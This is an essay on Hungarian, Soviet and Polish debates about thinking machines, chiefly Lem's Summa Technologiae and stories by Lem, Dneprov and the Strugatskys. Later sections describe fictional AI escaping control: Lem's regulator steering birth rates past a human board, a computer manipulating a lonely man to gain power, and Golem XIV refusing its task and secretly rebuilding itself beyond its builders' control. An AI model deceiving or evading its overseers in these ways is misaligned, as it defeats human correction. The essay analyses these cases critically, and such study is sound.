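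Benedikt based the limit she set for machines on reflection, the dialectical-materialist term for how one thing registers the influence of another. She argued that the parts of a computer can only switch between physical states, and that the machine responds in a human way only to things its program covers. Nobody can write a program that covers everything, because the world is inexhaustible. Each person also knows only part of the world, but Benedikt believed that this part has no fixed boundary. She added the familiar argument that higher forms of motion cannot be reduced to physics.

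This argument assumes that a program must provide for each kind of event separately. But a short rule for addition covers infinitely many sums, and the furnace computer worked out rules that its programmer did not know. Tondl's reply to *Machine and Thought* also applies here, because even if the world is inexhaustible, it does not follow that any particular ability is beyond machines.

Benedikt also rejected a forecast by the British writer P. E. Cleator that learning machines would become conscious and throw off human rule. She argued that a learning machine compares its attempts with a goal that people have set, so learning improves its methods but does not change the goal. She concluded that a machine could never turn against its builder's will, "provided there are no errors in the program".

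Sándor Székely (1963), in an article also titled *A kibernetika néhány filozófiai problémájáról*, dropped the argument from forms of motion. He wrote that a crane and a hand are very different, but both can lift an object. In the same way, a machine could share functions with a brain without anyone reducing the brain to physics. He followed the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár in defining cybernetics as the study of laws of organisation and information processing that hold for any form of motion.

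Székely then granted his opponents, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a machine that performs every known function of the brain. He argued that it would have only those functions and whatever follows from them, while the brain would keep developing new ways of thinking, which people must understand before they can build them into a machine. The machine might solve particular problems better than people do, but it would always lag behind human thought as a whole. To close the gap, people would need complete knowledge of the brain and its relations with the world, which, according to dialectical materialism, can be attained only in an endless process.

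The argument is weakest where it assumes that people must understand an ability before a machine can have it. Engineers now train language models to do things that nobody can fully explain, in people or in the models. Székely saw a possible exception, and mentioned in a footnote that sufficiently complex self-reproducing machines might build successors more complex than themselves. He admitted that this could change how the problem should be seen, but did not pursue it. He also advised against naming any specific thing that machines would never do, because differences between brain and machine usually began to shrink once someone correctly identified them.

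### Gáspár's catalogue of mistakes

András Gáspár (1976), in *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* (On the Limits of Outlook Behind Denials of Machine Thought), argued that a thinking robot was possible in principle. He admitted that he had first set out to prove the opposite, under the influence of the books he had read, and had changed his mind when he found their arguments untenable. He feared that Hungarian philosophy teachers were still passing these arguments on to students. He sorted the mistakes under four headings:

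1. **Changing the question.** Critics asked whether anyone could make an artificial human being or a society of machines. The real question was whether a robot could think well enough to take over more of people's work.
2. **Taking the computers of the day for all possible machines.** A program must exist before it runs, but a person need not have written it. Other programs in the machine could have produced it.
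3. **Making a mystery of living matter.** In the name of fighting crude materialism, critics assumed that only a system with the same parts and structure as the brain could do what the brain does.
4. **Demanding everything that accompanies human thought.** Critics required the robot to have joy, grief, ideology and a social life, without asking which of these thinking needs.

His favourite method was to "translate" a claim about thinking machines into one about something familiar:

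| Claim about machines | Gáspár's translation |
|---|---|
| It makes no sense to say that a machine has greater mental abilities than a person. The person simply solves more problems with it. | An aeroplane does not fly. A person simply flies better with an aeroplane than without one. |
| A machine's first program already contains, as abstract possibilities, every program it will later work out for itself. | An infant already knows, as abstract possibilities, everything it will later learn. |
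| A machine that works as the brain does must consist of protein. | An aircraft must have living wings. |
| A mathematician's mental work can arise only through human labour. | The ability to fly can arise only in a biological process. |

Gáspár's aeroplane example is a good reply to the Soviet view that computers are only tools. He distinguished a machine's relation to people from its relation to its surroundings. An aeroplane is a tool for its passengers, but it is still the aeroplane that stays in the air. A robot could likewise serve people while doing its own thinking about its task.

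The infant example is less fair. Gáspár conceded in a footnote that "is capable of" would be a more acceptable translation than "knows". With that change, the sentence about the infant is true. But then the original claim is no objection to machines, since it puts them in the same position as children.

These examples refute arguments that rely only on a difference in material or origin, but they do not prove that thinking resembles flying in the relevant way. Anyone can see that an aeroplane is in the air, whereas people disagree about what would show that a machine is thinking. Gáspár knew this and did not accept behaviour alone as evidence. He argued that however many good answers a machine has given, nobody can assume the next will be good without knowing how the machine is organised inside. He thought this was the main flaw in Turing's test.

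He therefore proposed to copy the brain's organisation. Scientists would work out how the brain is built and how it functions, engineers would make computer modules organised in the same way, and teachers would train the finished robots in something like a school. He claimed that anyone who denied this was possible was denying that people could understand the brain. He expected scientists to explain human consciousness within a few years, and truly thinking robots to come much later. Scientists still don't agree on an explanation of consciousness, and engineers built today's most capable systems without one.

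Gáspár wrote that society would presumably stop developing robots if they became dangerous. He put a question mark in brackets after the sentence.

### What Benedikt changed

Benedikt (1978) replied to Gáspár two years later in *A gondolkodási folyamatok gépi modellezésével kapcsolatos filozófiai problémákról* (Philosophical Problems of the Machine Modelling of Thought Processes). She agreed with most of his conclusions but complained that he had ignored recent work and been unfair to pioneers who had taken risks. She thought he should have aimed his criticism at teachers who still relied on twenty-year-old books.

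She now distinguished the question of how much of thinking a machine can model from the question of whether to call the result "thinking", which people had treated as one. She considered the first far more important because its answer would matter whatever people decided about the word.

Benedikt based her argument about single mental functions on a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had shown that a network of simplified nerve cells can produce any behaviour that can be defined exactly in a finite number of words. She concluded that no one is justified in claiming that a specific mental function is beyond machines, since a materialist must hold that people can in principle describe any such function.

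General abilities were harder to define. A programmer can define how to recognise a triangle, even one with curved or missing sides, but a full list of everything that looks alike could fill millions of volumes. John von Neumann had suggested that the shortest way to describe this ability might be to describe the connections in the visual part of the brain. Benedikt therefore expected that people would have to understand the brain's inner mechanisms before they could reproduce its general abilities.

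She also gave up the argument from forms of motion, which she had used in 1961. Following the Soviet philosopher Bazhenov, she wrote that physical parts do not make a computer merely physical, because a whole has laws that its parts lack. She knew of no acceptable proof that any component of thought was beyond machines, and considered it very unlikely that such a component existed.

She kept the idea of inexhaustibility but drew a weaker conclusion from it. In 1961 the idea had implied a gap that no technical progress could close. Now it meant only that nobody could reproduce all of human thought in a finite time. She doubted that anyone would need to, since the essentials might be enough.

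Benedikt's main example of something inexhaustible was human motives, and in discussing them she came close to withdrawing her earlier reassurance about control. She borrowed from Wiener the story of the monkey's paw, a charm that grants wishes. Its owner wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Benedikt compared the paw to a machine that takes account only of the motives people have deliberately programmed into it. The paw does exactly what its owner asks, so the danger lies in what he forgot to mention, rather than in programming errors, as it had in 1961.

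Benedikt agreed with Kolmogorov that the official definition of "thinking" needed revision. But she would apply the word to machines only if they matched human thought completely in at least one important respect, or closely in its essential properties. She recalled that before his lecture Marxists had unanimously denied that machines could think, but Borshchev and his colleagues had defended the possibility in a Soviet philosophical journal the year before.

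### Disagreeing with Moscow

Tondl criticised Soviet authors on both sides by name. He could do so partly because there was no single Soviet position in 1963, and some Soviet academician shared whichever view he took. Kopřiva had published a much more orthodox article in the same journal a year earlier. Both wrote before the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, so their articles don't show what Czech philosophers could publish afterwards.

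In Hungary, Székely wrote that "dogmatism" had led Marxist philosophers to call cybernetics a pseudoscience, and that this had harmed science and the economy in the socialist countries. Moscow had dropped the charge eight years earlier, yet the hostile article he cited was French, and he named no Soviet critic from those years.

Gáspár went further, as most of the writers he attacked were Soviet. He usually identified them by a number in his bibliography, so a reader had to look there to find that Boris Ukraintsev, by then head of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, had written the sentence about a machine's first program. Berg and Kolman were also on the list. Gáspár may have used numbers out of tact, or merely as his way of giving references, since he did name the Soviet physiologist Pyotr Anokhin when disagreeing with him.

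None of these authors questioned dialectical materialism itself. Benedikt drew on Bazhenov and Glushkov to argue against other Soviet writers, and Gáspár's harshest charge against the Soviet philosophers was that they were not consistent materialists.

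## Lem's forecast of machines more intelligent than people

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), the Polish writer best known for the novel *Solaris*, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves. He thought people would have to grow these machines instead of designing them, and so would not understand how they worked. He feared that people would come to depend on advice they could not check, though he did not expect the machines to revolt. Lem set out this forecast in *Summa Technologiae* (Lem, 2013), a work of non-fiction first published in Polish in 1964. He had begun working towards it in an earlier book, *Dialogi* (Dialogues, 1957).

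### Cybernetics in Kraków

After the war Lem studied medicine in Kraków and joined the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski's seminar on science. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) quotes his memories of the seminar. Choynowski wrote to research institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books, and Lem taught himself English to read them. He worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary, "almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs". He therefore learned cybernetics from its founding text when most Soviet readers could learn about it only from its critics.

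In October 1956, after Khrushchev's speech against Stalin, a new Polish leadership came to power and relaxed the censorship. *Dialogi* appeared the next year. Its two speakers, Hylas and Philonous, come from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. They first discuss a plan to bring the dead back to life by rebuilding them atom by atom. Philonous asks what would happen if someone made the copy while the original person was still alive. The original would not find himself in two bodies, and killing him would not move him into the copy. Eighteen years later, Glushkov proposed moving a self into a computer but had no answer to this problem.

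Lem treated the mind as the activity of a network with feedback. In his view, thinking depended on how the network was organised, so a network made of something other than nerve cells might also think. He applied the same idea to society. A centrally run economy works badly if reports reach the centre late or their writers are afraid to tell the truth. The centre then corrects errors that have already changed, and its orders make things worse. Replacing the officials does not help, because the fault lies in the connections between them. Lem was writing during a thaw, but such ideas became dangerous in East Germany a decade later.

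Majewski reads *Dialogi* as an attempt to build a complete theory of human beings from cybernetics. He thinks Lem saw the philosophical contradictions in this project and could not finish it coherently.

### Science runs out of people

*Summa* has a chapter on "intellectronics", Lem's name for the technology of artificial intelligence, including machines more intelligent than people. The chapter begins with a shortage of scientists. Lem regarded science as a channel that carries information about the world to a civilisation. People had widened this channel by recruiting more scientists, whose discoveries then raised more questions. The number of scientists was doubling every ten years, and Lem wrote that at this pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Growth therefore had to slow down, and he expected it to do so between 1994 and 2034.

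Lem estimated that the number of discoveries doubled every thirty years while the number of scientists grew eightfold, so discoveries per scientist were already falling by three quarters every thirty years. He also wrote that the world had about 100,000 scientific journals, that the number doubled every fifteen years, and that it would reach a million by 2000, but at that rate it would have reached only about 530,000. His main point does not depend on the journal forecast, since scientists cannot outnumber people.

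Once scientists became scarce, society would have to decide which research to drop, without knowing what discoveries it was giving up. Lem compared this to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which someone who buys only half the tickets may win nothing. With those numbers, the buyer would almost certainly win something, because half the tickets would include about five hundred winners. The worry makes more sense if a civilisation needs one particular discovery, and Lem gave an example. If coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would probably not have had the means to develop nuclear power.

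Lem described civilisation as playing a game against nature. It loses if it has to abandon whole fields of research, and it draws if it shuts itself inside an artificial world. To win, it must be able to widen without limit the channel through which it gathers knowledge. Lem thought large numbers of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number, like that of human scientists, could not grow forever. A civilisation would need either much stronger minds or a way to gather knowledge without minds.

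### A mind that nobody designed

Lem took the idea of a stronger mind from Ross Ashby, who had proposed an intelligence amplifier that would multiply intellectual power as an engine multiplies muscle power. Lem calculated that a machine that strengthened the mind as much as industrial machines strengthen the body would have an IQ of 10,000, about a hundred times the average. The highest human IQs are around 180 or 190. Lem's number is only figurative, since IQ tests compare people with one another and their scores have no meaning so far outside the human range.

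An engineer who wants to build a machine more intelligent than people faces a paradox. If he writes its program, the program limits the machine's intelligence to what he could work out himself. Lem compared building the machine this way to lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilogram weight tied to one's feet. Lem's solution was to do without the program. A man who jumps over a ditch does not first measure gravity and the strength of his muscles. His nervous system does something equivalent to the necessary mathematics, but he could not write it down. An engineer could likewise put together a system from parts he does not understand and keep it if it gives the right results.

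Lem gave the example of an experiment in which someone fed powdered iron to ciliates, which are single-celled animals, in an aquarium and then influenced their movements with a magnet. Changes in the magnetic field were the input and the movements were the output, and the experimenter did not need to know how a ciliate works. Lem admitted that such trials had led to no breakthrough. He also ruled out repeating natural evolution with machines, because it would take at least hundreds of thousands of years. He suggested searching among living cells, chemical solutions and solid materials, but wrote that nobody yet knew where to begin.

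The finished intelligence amplifier would be a black box even to its builder. Lem pointed out that people already use a black box, their own brain, since they think without knowing how it works. He also argued that very complex systems have no algorithm, since they may behave differently when the same situation occurs twice. This argument is weaker, because a program that rolls dice also behaves differently each time, but its author can still write down every rule it follows.

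Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the method behind today's language models. There is a good case for this. Engineers train these networks until the outputs are right, but cannot tell just by inspecting a network how it produces them. Lem also called perceptrons, early forms of these networks, an important step towards machines that could read. But he expected the breakthrough to come from new materials, whereas engineers made it with ordinary digital computers and a training procedure they understand completely. A short program can therefore produce a system that outperforms the programmer, so the paradox was less of an obstacle than Lem thought.

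### Unlike a human being

Lem thought it pointless to argue about whether anyone could build an artificial human. He was sure that engineers would one day be able to copy a human brain, and equally sure that none of them would do it, just as physicists can turn mercury into gold, as the alchemists hoped to, but have no reason to. He thought a sufficiently complex machine might develop a personality, but one nothing like a human's. He therefore dismissed the revolt of the machines as a modern version of a medieval myth about Satan, though he expected dangers that nobody could yet imagine.

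Lem thought that consciousness would arise in machines only by accident, if at all, because an engineer cares whether a machine works and not whether it feels. To show how hard it would be to tell whether a machine was conscious, he imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, with a hundred trillion recorded answers that cover every likely question. It may laugh at a joke, though it understands nothing. A questioner can expose it by asking it later to retell the joke in its own words. The designer then builds a new model with a memory, and after each further failure he builds another with some new ability, such as recognising the same question in different words. Model 10,000 is an ordinary intelligent machine, and Lem asked which model was the first to be conscious.

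Lem answered that no model in the series was the first to be conscious, and that the machines in between had "ever more" consciousness. The series does not prove this, because under the law of quantity and quality, many small changes can suddenly produce a new property. Lem also assumed that any machine able to converse well enough is conscious, which his opponents disputed.

### The machine that regulates a society

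Lem's most original argument concerns government. He began with a proposal by the British management theorist Stafford Beer for a steelworks with an automatic "brain" that would keep it in balance, much as an organism keeps itself alive. Beer left the important decisions to a board of owners. Lem replied that the brain would make moral decisions anyway, for instance by dismissing workers or ruining a competitor. A rule that protected the workers might make the brain treat competitors worse. The obvious remedy is to put a more powerful machine in charge of all the others, with the task of keeping the economy stable and the standard of living high.

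He then worked through what such a regulator might do:

1. It calculates that the population is growing faster than the economy can provide for, so that in perhaps thirty years living standards will start to fall.
2. It receives a report on a harmless chemical that reduces the time when a woman can conceive from more than a hundred days a year to only a few. The best plan is to add this to the drinking water secretly, since people who knew about it would drink from wells.
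3. Its builders have foreseen such "cryptocracy", or secret rule. They have programmed it to announce every change it plans, and a board of human advisers can stop it. The board forbids the chemical.
4. The regulator tries other methods, such as encouraging late marriage and rewarding small families, but these may not be enough.
5. It finds that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that is harmless by itself. Many men have long taken another medicine, against baldness, which causes a second mutation. Fertility drops when the two mutations meet in the same person.
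6. The regulator reports the connection to the board. The board's scientists test the tooth medicine on animals, which do not take anything for baldness, and find no effect on fertility.
7. The regulator promotes the medicine by every means it has. As the two genes spread, the birth rate falls and living standards remain stable.

The regulator has broken no rule and hidden nothing. It has no information about genes and has only found a correlation that helps it do its job. Lem stressed that it is neither cunning nor malicious. Nobody orders people to have fewer children, and they see only a useful medicine.

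Lem admitted that the example was primitive, and the board does seem careless. It has heard that births fall among people who take the medicine, so it could study those people instead of animals and ask what else they take. But a real regulator would use a huge number of such correlations, most less direct than this one, and the board could not investigate them all.

Fixed rules fail for a related reason, because a rule can forbid only what its author has thought of. Lem suggested that after a hundred years people might discover that maintaining stability had left every sixth child with a short tail. They might also become less intelligent, because clever people are harder to regulate. Giving a board a general power to stop the machine does not solve this either. If the board uses the power rarely, it will miss harmful plans that look harmless, and if it uses it often, nobody is really regulating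 the economy. It is also unclear whose interests the board would represent. Lem set his example in a capitalist country, which made it safe to print in Poland. But he added that a regulator built into a newly designed society could also come into conflict with that society later, because societies change their goals.

Lem concluded that people should use such machines to study society but keep the decisions for themselves. Later in the chapter he doubted that people could keep control of the decisions. He imagined machines coordinating the economy of each continent, with people settling conflicts between the machines. These people would need machines of their own to understand the problem. If those machines gave a different answer, nobody could tell which was right, and the supreme human controller might as well toss a coin. Lem's dilemma was that a coordinator is not worth building if it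 takes in no more than a person can, but if it takes in more, nobody can judge its decisions unaided.

The dilemma leaves out problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. People can check a completed crossword that they could not have solved. But economic advice is seldom like this, because nobody can rerun the same year with a different plan. Lem considered a law against machines too complex for people to check and called it "pure fiction", since a growing economy would need such machines.

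In Lem's last version, the regulator only gives advice, which people are free to refuse. Whenever they do, they later find that the advice was better than their own decision. Lem wrote that after several painful lessons, humanity might become a well-behaved child. People would still make the final decisions but would have no good reason to decide anything for themselves. Glushkov treated such an arrangement as a convenience, but Lem saw a loss in it even if the machine was always right.

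### Farming information

An amplifier would still be a kind of brain, and Lem thought brains were badly suited to science. Like Kolmogorov, he contrasted the slalom skier with the mathematician, and he argued that the skier has the advantage because the brain evolved to control a body. A fertilised egg does even better, since it builds an organism without writing any equations. Lem therefore proposed growing scientific theories as nature grows organisms.

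Evolution preserves whatever survives in its environment. On an information farm, the survivors would be whatever represents the environment most accurately. The farm would work as follows:

1. Scientists choose a phenomenon and decide which of its features matter. Chemists make several trillion large molecules that change over time, roughly as the phenomenon does.
2. The molecules pass through a "sieve", a device that measures the real phenomenon and releases particles that carry the result in chemical form.
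3. Molecules that have reached the matching state bind to these particles, as antibodies bind to their targets, and go on to the next sieve. The rest drop out.
4. After many sieves, the remaining molecules are working models of that one phenomenon.
5. A second generation of molecules models the first and leaves out some of its features. Molecules that leave out something essential make wrong predictions and drop out. The survivors contain only what a whole class of phenomena has in common, which is a theory of that class.

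In principle, further generations could produce theories of theories. The scheme has the same basic logic as machine learning, which also keeps whatever predicts well, and it shares the weakness that candidates can pass tests by luck. Suppose there are four trillion molecules and each sieve tests for one of two equally likely states. Even if none of the molecules modelled anything, half would pass each test, so about one would probably remain after 42 sieves. The farm would need many more tests than that, or much more detailed ones.

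Lem also claimed that people could translate the finished theories into a language they understood. This seems to conflict with the chapter on intellectronics, where he argued that a machine's theory of society might remain too complicated for people however much the machine simplified it. He acknowledged that the farm was impractical, comparing himself to a master who taught dragon fighting to a student who could never find a dragon.

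### The dispute with Kołakowski

Some Polish philosophers engaged with *Summa*. Leszek Kołakowski, a Warsaw philosopher who had moved from orthodox Marxism to open criticism of the Party's doctrine, reviewed it in November 1964. *Stanisław Lem*, an article in the journal *Edukacja Filozoficzna*, lists his review as "Information and Utopia", along with a discussion of the book that the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* printed in 1965.

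In *Kołakowski i Lem* (Kolwas, 2010), the main charge against Lem is that he was an outstanding ideologist of scientistic technocracy, meaning rule by experts who accept only scientific knowledge. Kołakowski and Lem also disagreed about whether speculation about future technology was harmful, whether people need metaphysics, and whether scientific discoveries can affect philosophical questions. Kołakowski believed that people cannot avoid asking what the world means and that science cannot tell them. Lem had written in *Summa* that no religion can do anything for humanity, because it is not empirical knowledge.

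The charge of technocracy fits Lem's remarks on religion better than his chapter on machines. An ideologist of technocracy would hardly have argued that a perfect technocrat would turn its subjects into children. Lem wanted people to keep making the decisions because they want to choose their society's goals, and a regulator cannot choose these for them. Here he was close to Kołakowski, who also denied that science could answer every important question. Kolwas finds that the two often reached similar conclusions, but that their different outlooks prevented a real exchange and left a lasting personal antagonism.

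Lem gave way on one point, and later editions of *Summa Technologiae* left out a chapter on art and technology that Kołakowski had attacked severely, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. In 1988, however, Lem remarked that the chapter's subject had since become topical. He returned to Kołakowski's review in his 1991 essay "Thirty Years Later". By then engineers were building virtual reality, which *Summa* had described as "phantomatics", and Lem used this to show that he had been writing about real possibilities.

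### Later judgments

Lem was not always so pleased with the book. In the same essay, quoted by Brown, he wrote that he had not been sure what he was trying to accomplish and that "even the overall structure eluded me at the time". In a comment on Lem.pl, his official website, he said he had been wrong to assume that people would soon create artificial intelligence. He added that because the hero of *Summa* was a "Constructor", a perfectly rational being, he had not considered whether investors would pay for biotechnology or what people would do with it out of a liking for evil.

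Majewski makes a similar criticism. He reads *Summa* as a utopian plan for humans to take over their own evolution and redesign their bodies, and argues that the plan depends on people being rational. He also finds that American posthumanists, who since the 1980s have wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, resemble Lem only by accident.

In *Existential Technologies*, Konior draws almost the opposite lesson from *Summa*. She reads it as casting doubt on the belief that people control technology at all, and asks whether they are the "conductors of this process, or its instruments". She mentions cryptocracy only briefly, as one of the ordinary ethical worries that Lem discussed. Yet the regulator is some of the best evidence for her reading, because its builders are rational and well-meaning and still lose control of it. Majewski's reading better fits the later chapters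 on redesigning the human body, because there Lem wrote as if the Constructor could choose a goal and reach it.

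## Soviet and Polish stories of machines that escape their makers' control

Lem and several Soviet writers also argued about thinking machines in fiction, where they could explore outcomes that the official philosophy ruled out. In 1958, a Soviet magazine printed a story in which machines that build improved copies of themselves kill their designer. In their 1968 collection, Berg and colleagues insisted that even such machines would only be serving a purpose people had given them.

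Fiction and science often appeared side by side. The popular science magazine *Znanie – sila* (Knowledge Is Power) ran stories among its articles, and the 1968 collection included pieces by Lem and Sever Gansovsky as well as Kolmogorov's lecture. Majewski writes that Lem's fiction was popular across the bloc from the 1950s but that scientists did not think it worth discussing thoroughly. Kolmogorov, however, praised Lem's "Friend", and Pushkin and Pospelov named their giromat after a machine in one of his novels.

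In these Soviet and Polish stories, machines become dangerous by carrying out a goal too literally, by changing under selection, or by developing concerns that people do not share. One coherent story is enough to cast doubt on the claim that a machine could never act against its maker's purpose. A story cannot show how likely that outcome is, because the author decides what happens, but readers can still check whether each step follows from the last.

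### Goals carried out too literally

In Anatoly Dneprov's "Suema" (1958), short for "self-improving electronic machine", an engineer builds a machine that can read, talk and move about, and gives it a drive to gather knowledge. Suema eventually wants to know how a living person differs from a machine, so it tries to cut the engineer open, and he barely escapes. Suema bears him no ill will, but he built it to learn and gave it no reason to treat his body differently from any other object of study.

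Lem treated the same problem comically in *The Cyberiad* (1965), a book of tales about two inventors, Trurl and Klapaucius, who are robots themselves. Trurl builds a machine that can make anything beginning with the letter *n*. Klapaucius tests it by ordering it to make Nothing, and it begins removing things from the universe. He begs it to stop, and it does. But it can restore only things that begin with *n*, so the rest are lost for good. Klapaucius can stop the machine at any time, but he doesn't see what it is doing until some of the damage is permanent.

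Both failures look easy to prevent only because readers have seen what went wrong. The engineer could have forbidden Suema to injure people, and Trurl could have explained that making Nothing means doing nothing. *The future of AI* (2021) likewise reads *The Cyberiad* as a warning to societies that entrust their lives to AI without first asking the right questions.

"Suema" is the more serious warning. Current language models rarely misread an ordinary request as badly as Trurl's machine does. But Suema could know that the engineer objects to being cut open and still do it, because nothing in its design gives his objection any weight.

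### Selection among machines

Dneprov (1919–1975) was a physicist at an institute of the Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press (2018). In his "Crabs on the Island", also from 1958, a military engineer named Cookling lands on a desert island with ten crates. Seven hold blocks of iron, copper and zinc, which he and his assistant spend three days scattering and burying. The last holds a metal crab of no more than ten pounds, with a mirror on its back that turns to follow the sun. Cookling says he has come to test Darwin's theory.

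By the next morning there are two crabs. Each builds others from the metal it finds, and the copies differ slightly. If the seven crates held 7,000 pounds of metal, enough for 700 crabs, and the number of crabs doubled every day, the metal would run out within ten days. After that, a crab could get more only by taking other crabs apart, so the crabs that were best at this would leave the most copies. Cookling wants this struggle to breed a better weapon, which an army could release in enemy country to eat the enemy's tanks and guns. Instead, an enormous crab kills him for the metal in his false teeth.

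Cookling wanted crabs that were good at destroying the enemy, but selection favoured crabs that were good at getting metal. Such crabs served his purpose only as long as the nearest metal belonged to the enemy. They could be dangerous without thinking and without anyone giving them a bad order. Dneprov could therefore write about machines that nobody could control, even though he denied in "The Game" that machines think.

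Kolmogorov began his 1961 lecture by asking whether machines could reproduce, and whether their descendants could become much better than the originals. Dneprov's story also raises the question of what they would become better at. The copying is the least plausible part of the story, since a ten-pound device has to do the work of a foundry and a machine shop. The selection is more plausible, because it follows once machines copy themselves imperfectly and compete for materials.

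Lem took the idea further in his novel *The Invincible* (1964), in which a spaceship of that name looks for a lost sister ship on the planet Regis III. The crew's biologist, Lauda, works out a likely history of the planet:

1. Millions of years ago, visitors from another star landed there and died out, but some of their machines survived.
2. The machines could repair and copy themselves, and began to compete for energy and materials.
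3. Large, intelligent machines needed a great deal of energy. Tiny ones could live on sunlight and needed little metal.
4. The tiny machines destroyed the intelligent ones.

The winners look like metal flies. A single fly can do almost nothing, but when threatened, the flies gather into clouds and produce magnetic fields that wipe the memories of people and machines. The sister ship's crew died surrounded by food because they had forgotten how to look after themselves. The *Invincible* sends out its most powerful fighting machine, but the cloud damages the machine's electronic brain, and it becomes a danger to its own side.

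In *The Invincible*, intelligent machines need a lot of energy to survive, and they lose to machines that need less. Lem challenges the assumption that machines left to evolve would become cleverer. However, his planet has had no people on it for millions of years. Where people own the factories, they choose which machines get copied, and they usually prefer useful ones. "Crabs" and *The Invincible* warn about giving up that choice.

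### Machines with desires of their own

In two other early stories, machines develop desires nobody had planned. In "Spontaneous Reflex" (1958), by the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, a robot called Urm gets bored. It leaves its room, wanders around the research station frightening people and breaking things, and has to be cornered with bulldozers. Its designers conclude that its brain has become complex enough to form a desire for new impressions. The Strugatskys relied here on the law of quantity and quality, as Andryushchenko's critics did two years later. The title is a joke on Pavlov, since a reflex is a response to a stimulus and a spontaneous reflex would have no stimulus.

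In Lem's "Friend" (1959), a timid, lonely man named Harden asks a young radio enthusiast to help him build some equipment for a friend. The friend turns out to be a huge computer that wants to rule humanity and has won Harden over to do the physical work it cannot do itself. Its owners could guard every switch and still lose control, because it exploits a person's need for company. This method is much more convincing than the motive, since Lem does little to explain why a computer would want power. By 1964, in *Summa Technologiae*, he was dismissing the revolt of the machines as a myth.

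Gansovsky's *Day of Wrath* (2016), the English translation of a 1964 story, is about living creatures rather than machines, but it separates intelligence from human feeling more sharply. Beings of superior intellect, produced by a biological experiment, terrorise the Russian countryside. One of them has told a commission that it must be human because it knows higher mathematics, and asks whether people have anything else. In the 1968 collection, Gansovsky answered that a person also needs a culture and a social life.

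### Golem XIV refuses its task

Lem wrote about such a mind at greatest length in "Golem XIV", which consists mainly of lectures by an American supercomputer, with a foreword by a scientist who admires it and a reply from the Pentagon's side. The work came out in 1973 in a collection of introductions to imaginary books, and Lem added a second lecture for a separate edition in 1981. The English version is in his *Imaginary Magnitude*.

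In the story, American generals of the 1980s plan a machine that will weigh military, economic and political facts and keep the United States supreme. They find no evidence that the Soviet Union is building anything similar, and take this as proof that it is doing so in secret. The designers know that a lesser mind cannot simply assemble a greater one, so they breed programs inside the federal computer network at night, producing 65 generations in barely a decade. Lem had ruled out evolving machines in *Summa* because it would take too long, but in the story the network makes it fast enough.

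The designers are looking for a threshold above which a machine can go on improving itself. The Pentagon's spokesman compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If every 100 fissions cause 90 more, the next round has 81 and the reaction dies out. If they cause 110, the next round has 121 and the reaction keeps growing.

The machines also need the right values, such as the national interest and obedience to the President. The designers build these in, as evolution built in the sexual urge, which nobody can abolish by deciding to. They do not teach them as ethics, because a student can reject what a teacher says. Professor Patch warns that a sufficiently intelligent machine may question every principle built into it, and will find a way around those it cannot openly disobey. Officials mock him. In 2019 a machine built specially for loyalty testing passes every test. The series that follows is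 named "Golem", in which the "E" stands for "ethically stabilized".

The project then begins to fail. Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence. Golem XIV, asked to help draw up the year's plans for nuclear attack, says it has no interest in American supremacy and does not change its position when threatened with dismantling. Its successor, Honest Annie, stops answering after nine months of education. The government has spent 276 billion dollars on machines that are more interested in philosophy than in war. Lem was writing satire and did not plan the dates carefully, since the first Golem enters service in 2020 and the sixth commands NATO's manoeuvres that same year.

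Golem XIV also deceives its builders by secretly rebuilding itself until they can no longer control it. When Congress asks why, it compares itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos everything about the feathers and wax he used to escape. The loyalty tests fail partly because the designers ran them on weaker machines, and partly because a machine that understands its position can choose what to reveal.

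### Why its builders could not foresee its aims

Golem's lectures help to explain the failure, although Golem never presents them as a comment on its designers' method. Golem says that evolution made bodies that pass on the genetic code. Animals could not understand this purpose, so evolution gave them hunger, desire and pain, which made them behave as if they did. People learned to satisfy the desires without serving the purpose, and someone who knew only what evolution selects for would not have predicted contraception or monasteries. The designers copied evolution's method even though humans, its best-known product, had already found ways around it.

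Golem also argues that people confuse intelligence with being a person. In animals, the drive to survive came first and intelligence developed later to serve it, so people have only seen the two together. A machine can have intelligence without the drive. Golem says it is nobody in particular, that it feels no love and does not want to, and that becoming a person would make it less intelligent. The foreword draws the comforting conclusion that such a machine has no interest in power. Golem promises that it would not even defend itself if people tried to destroy it.

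Lem does not explain why Golem's one remaining aim, an intense curiosity, survives self-examination when its loyalty to the President does not. A mind can question a value and decide to keep it. If curiosity can last, perhaps designers could find other aims that would last too. Curiosity also makes Golem's promise harder to believe, since a dismantled machine cannot learn anything. Golem had also secretly escaped its builders' control before, when that suited its plans.

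The story therefore gives no reason to expect that a superhuman machine would be harmless. Golem turned out to be a philosopher instead of the strategist its builders wanted. If they could not foresee its aims, they might just as easily have built something worse. Golem remarks that Honest Annie could release nuclear energy at a great distance just by thinking. It raises the question of why she does not interfere in world affairs but answers only for itself, so its audience learns nothing about her intentions.

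### What Golem says about human reason

In its first lecture, Golem gives an unflattering account of people. It argues that animals inherit instructions for almost everything they must do, but human beings lost most of theirs and got intelligence as a makeshift replacement. Intelligence did not tell them what to live for, so they invented cultures and, to make the rules binding, attributed them to gods or spirits. Once people compared cultures and saw that all of them were human inventions, the rules lost much of their force.

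Golem even denies that evolution made progress. An alga lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle lives on mice that live on plants. Golem calls this decline, because it considers the chemistry of a single cell far more ingenious than bones and a heart that pumps blood. In its account, the brain began as a way to control bodies that had become too complicated to hold together. The brain deals well with the outside world and can detect even the sound of a falling leaf, so people wrongly assume that it can understand itself equally well, although they cannot feel the arteries of their own hearts.

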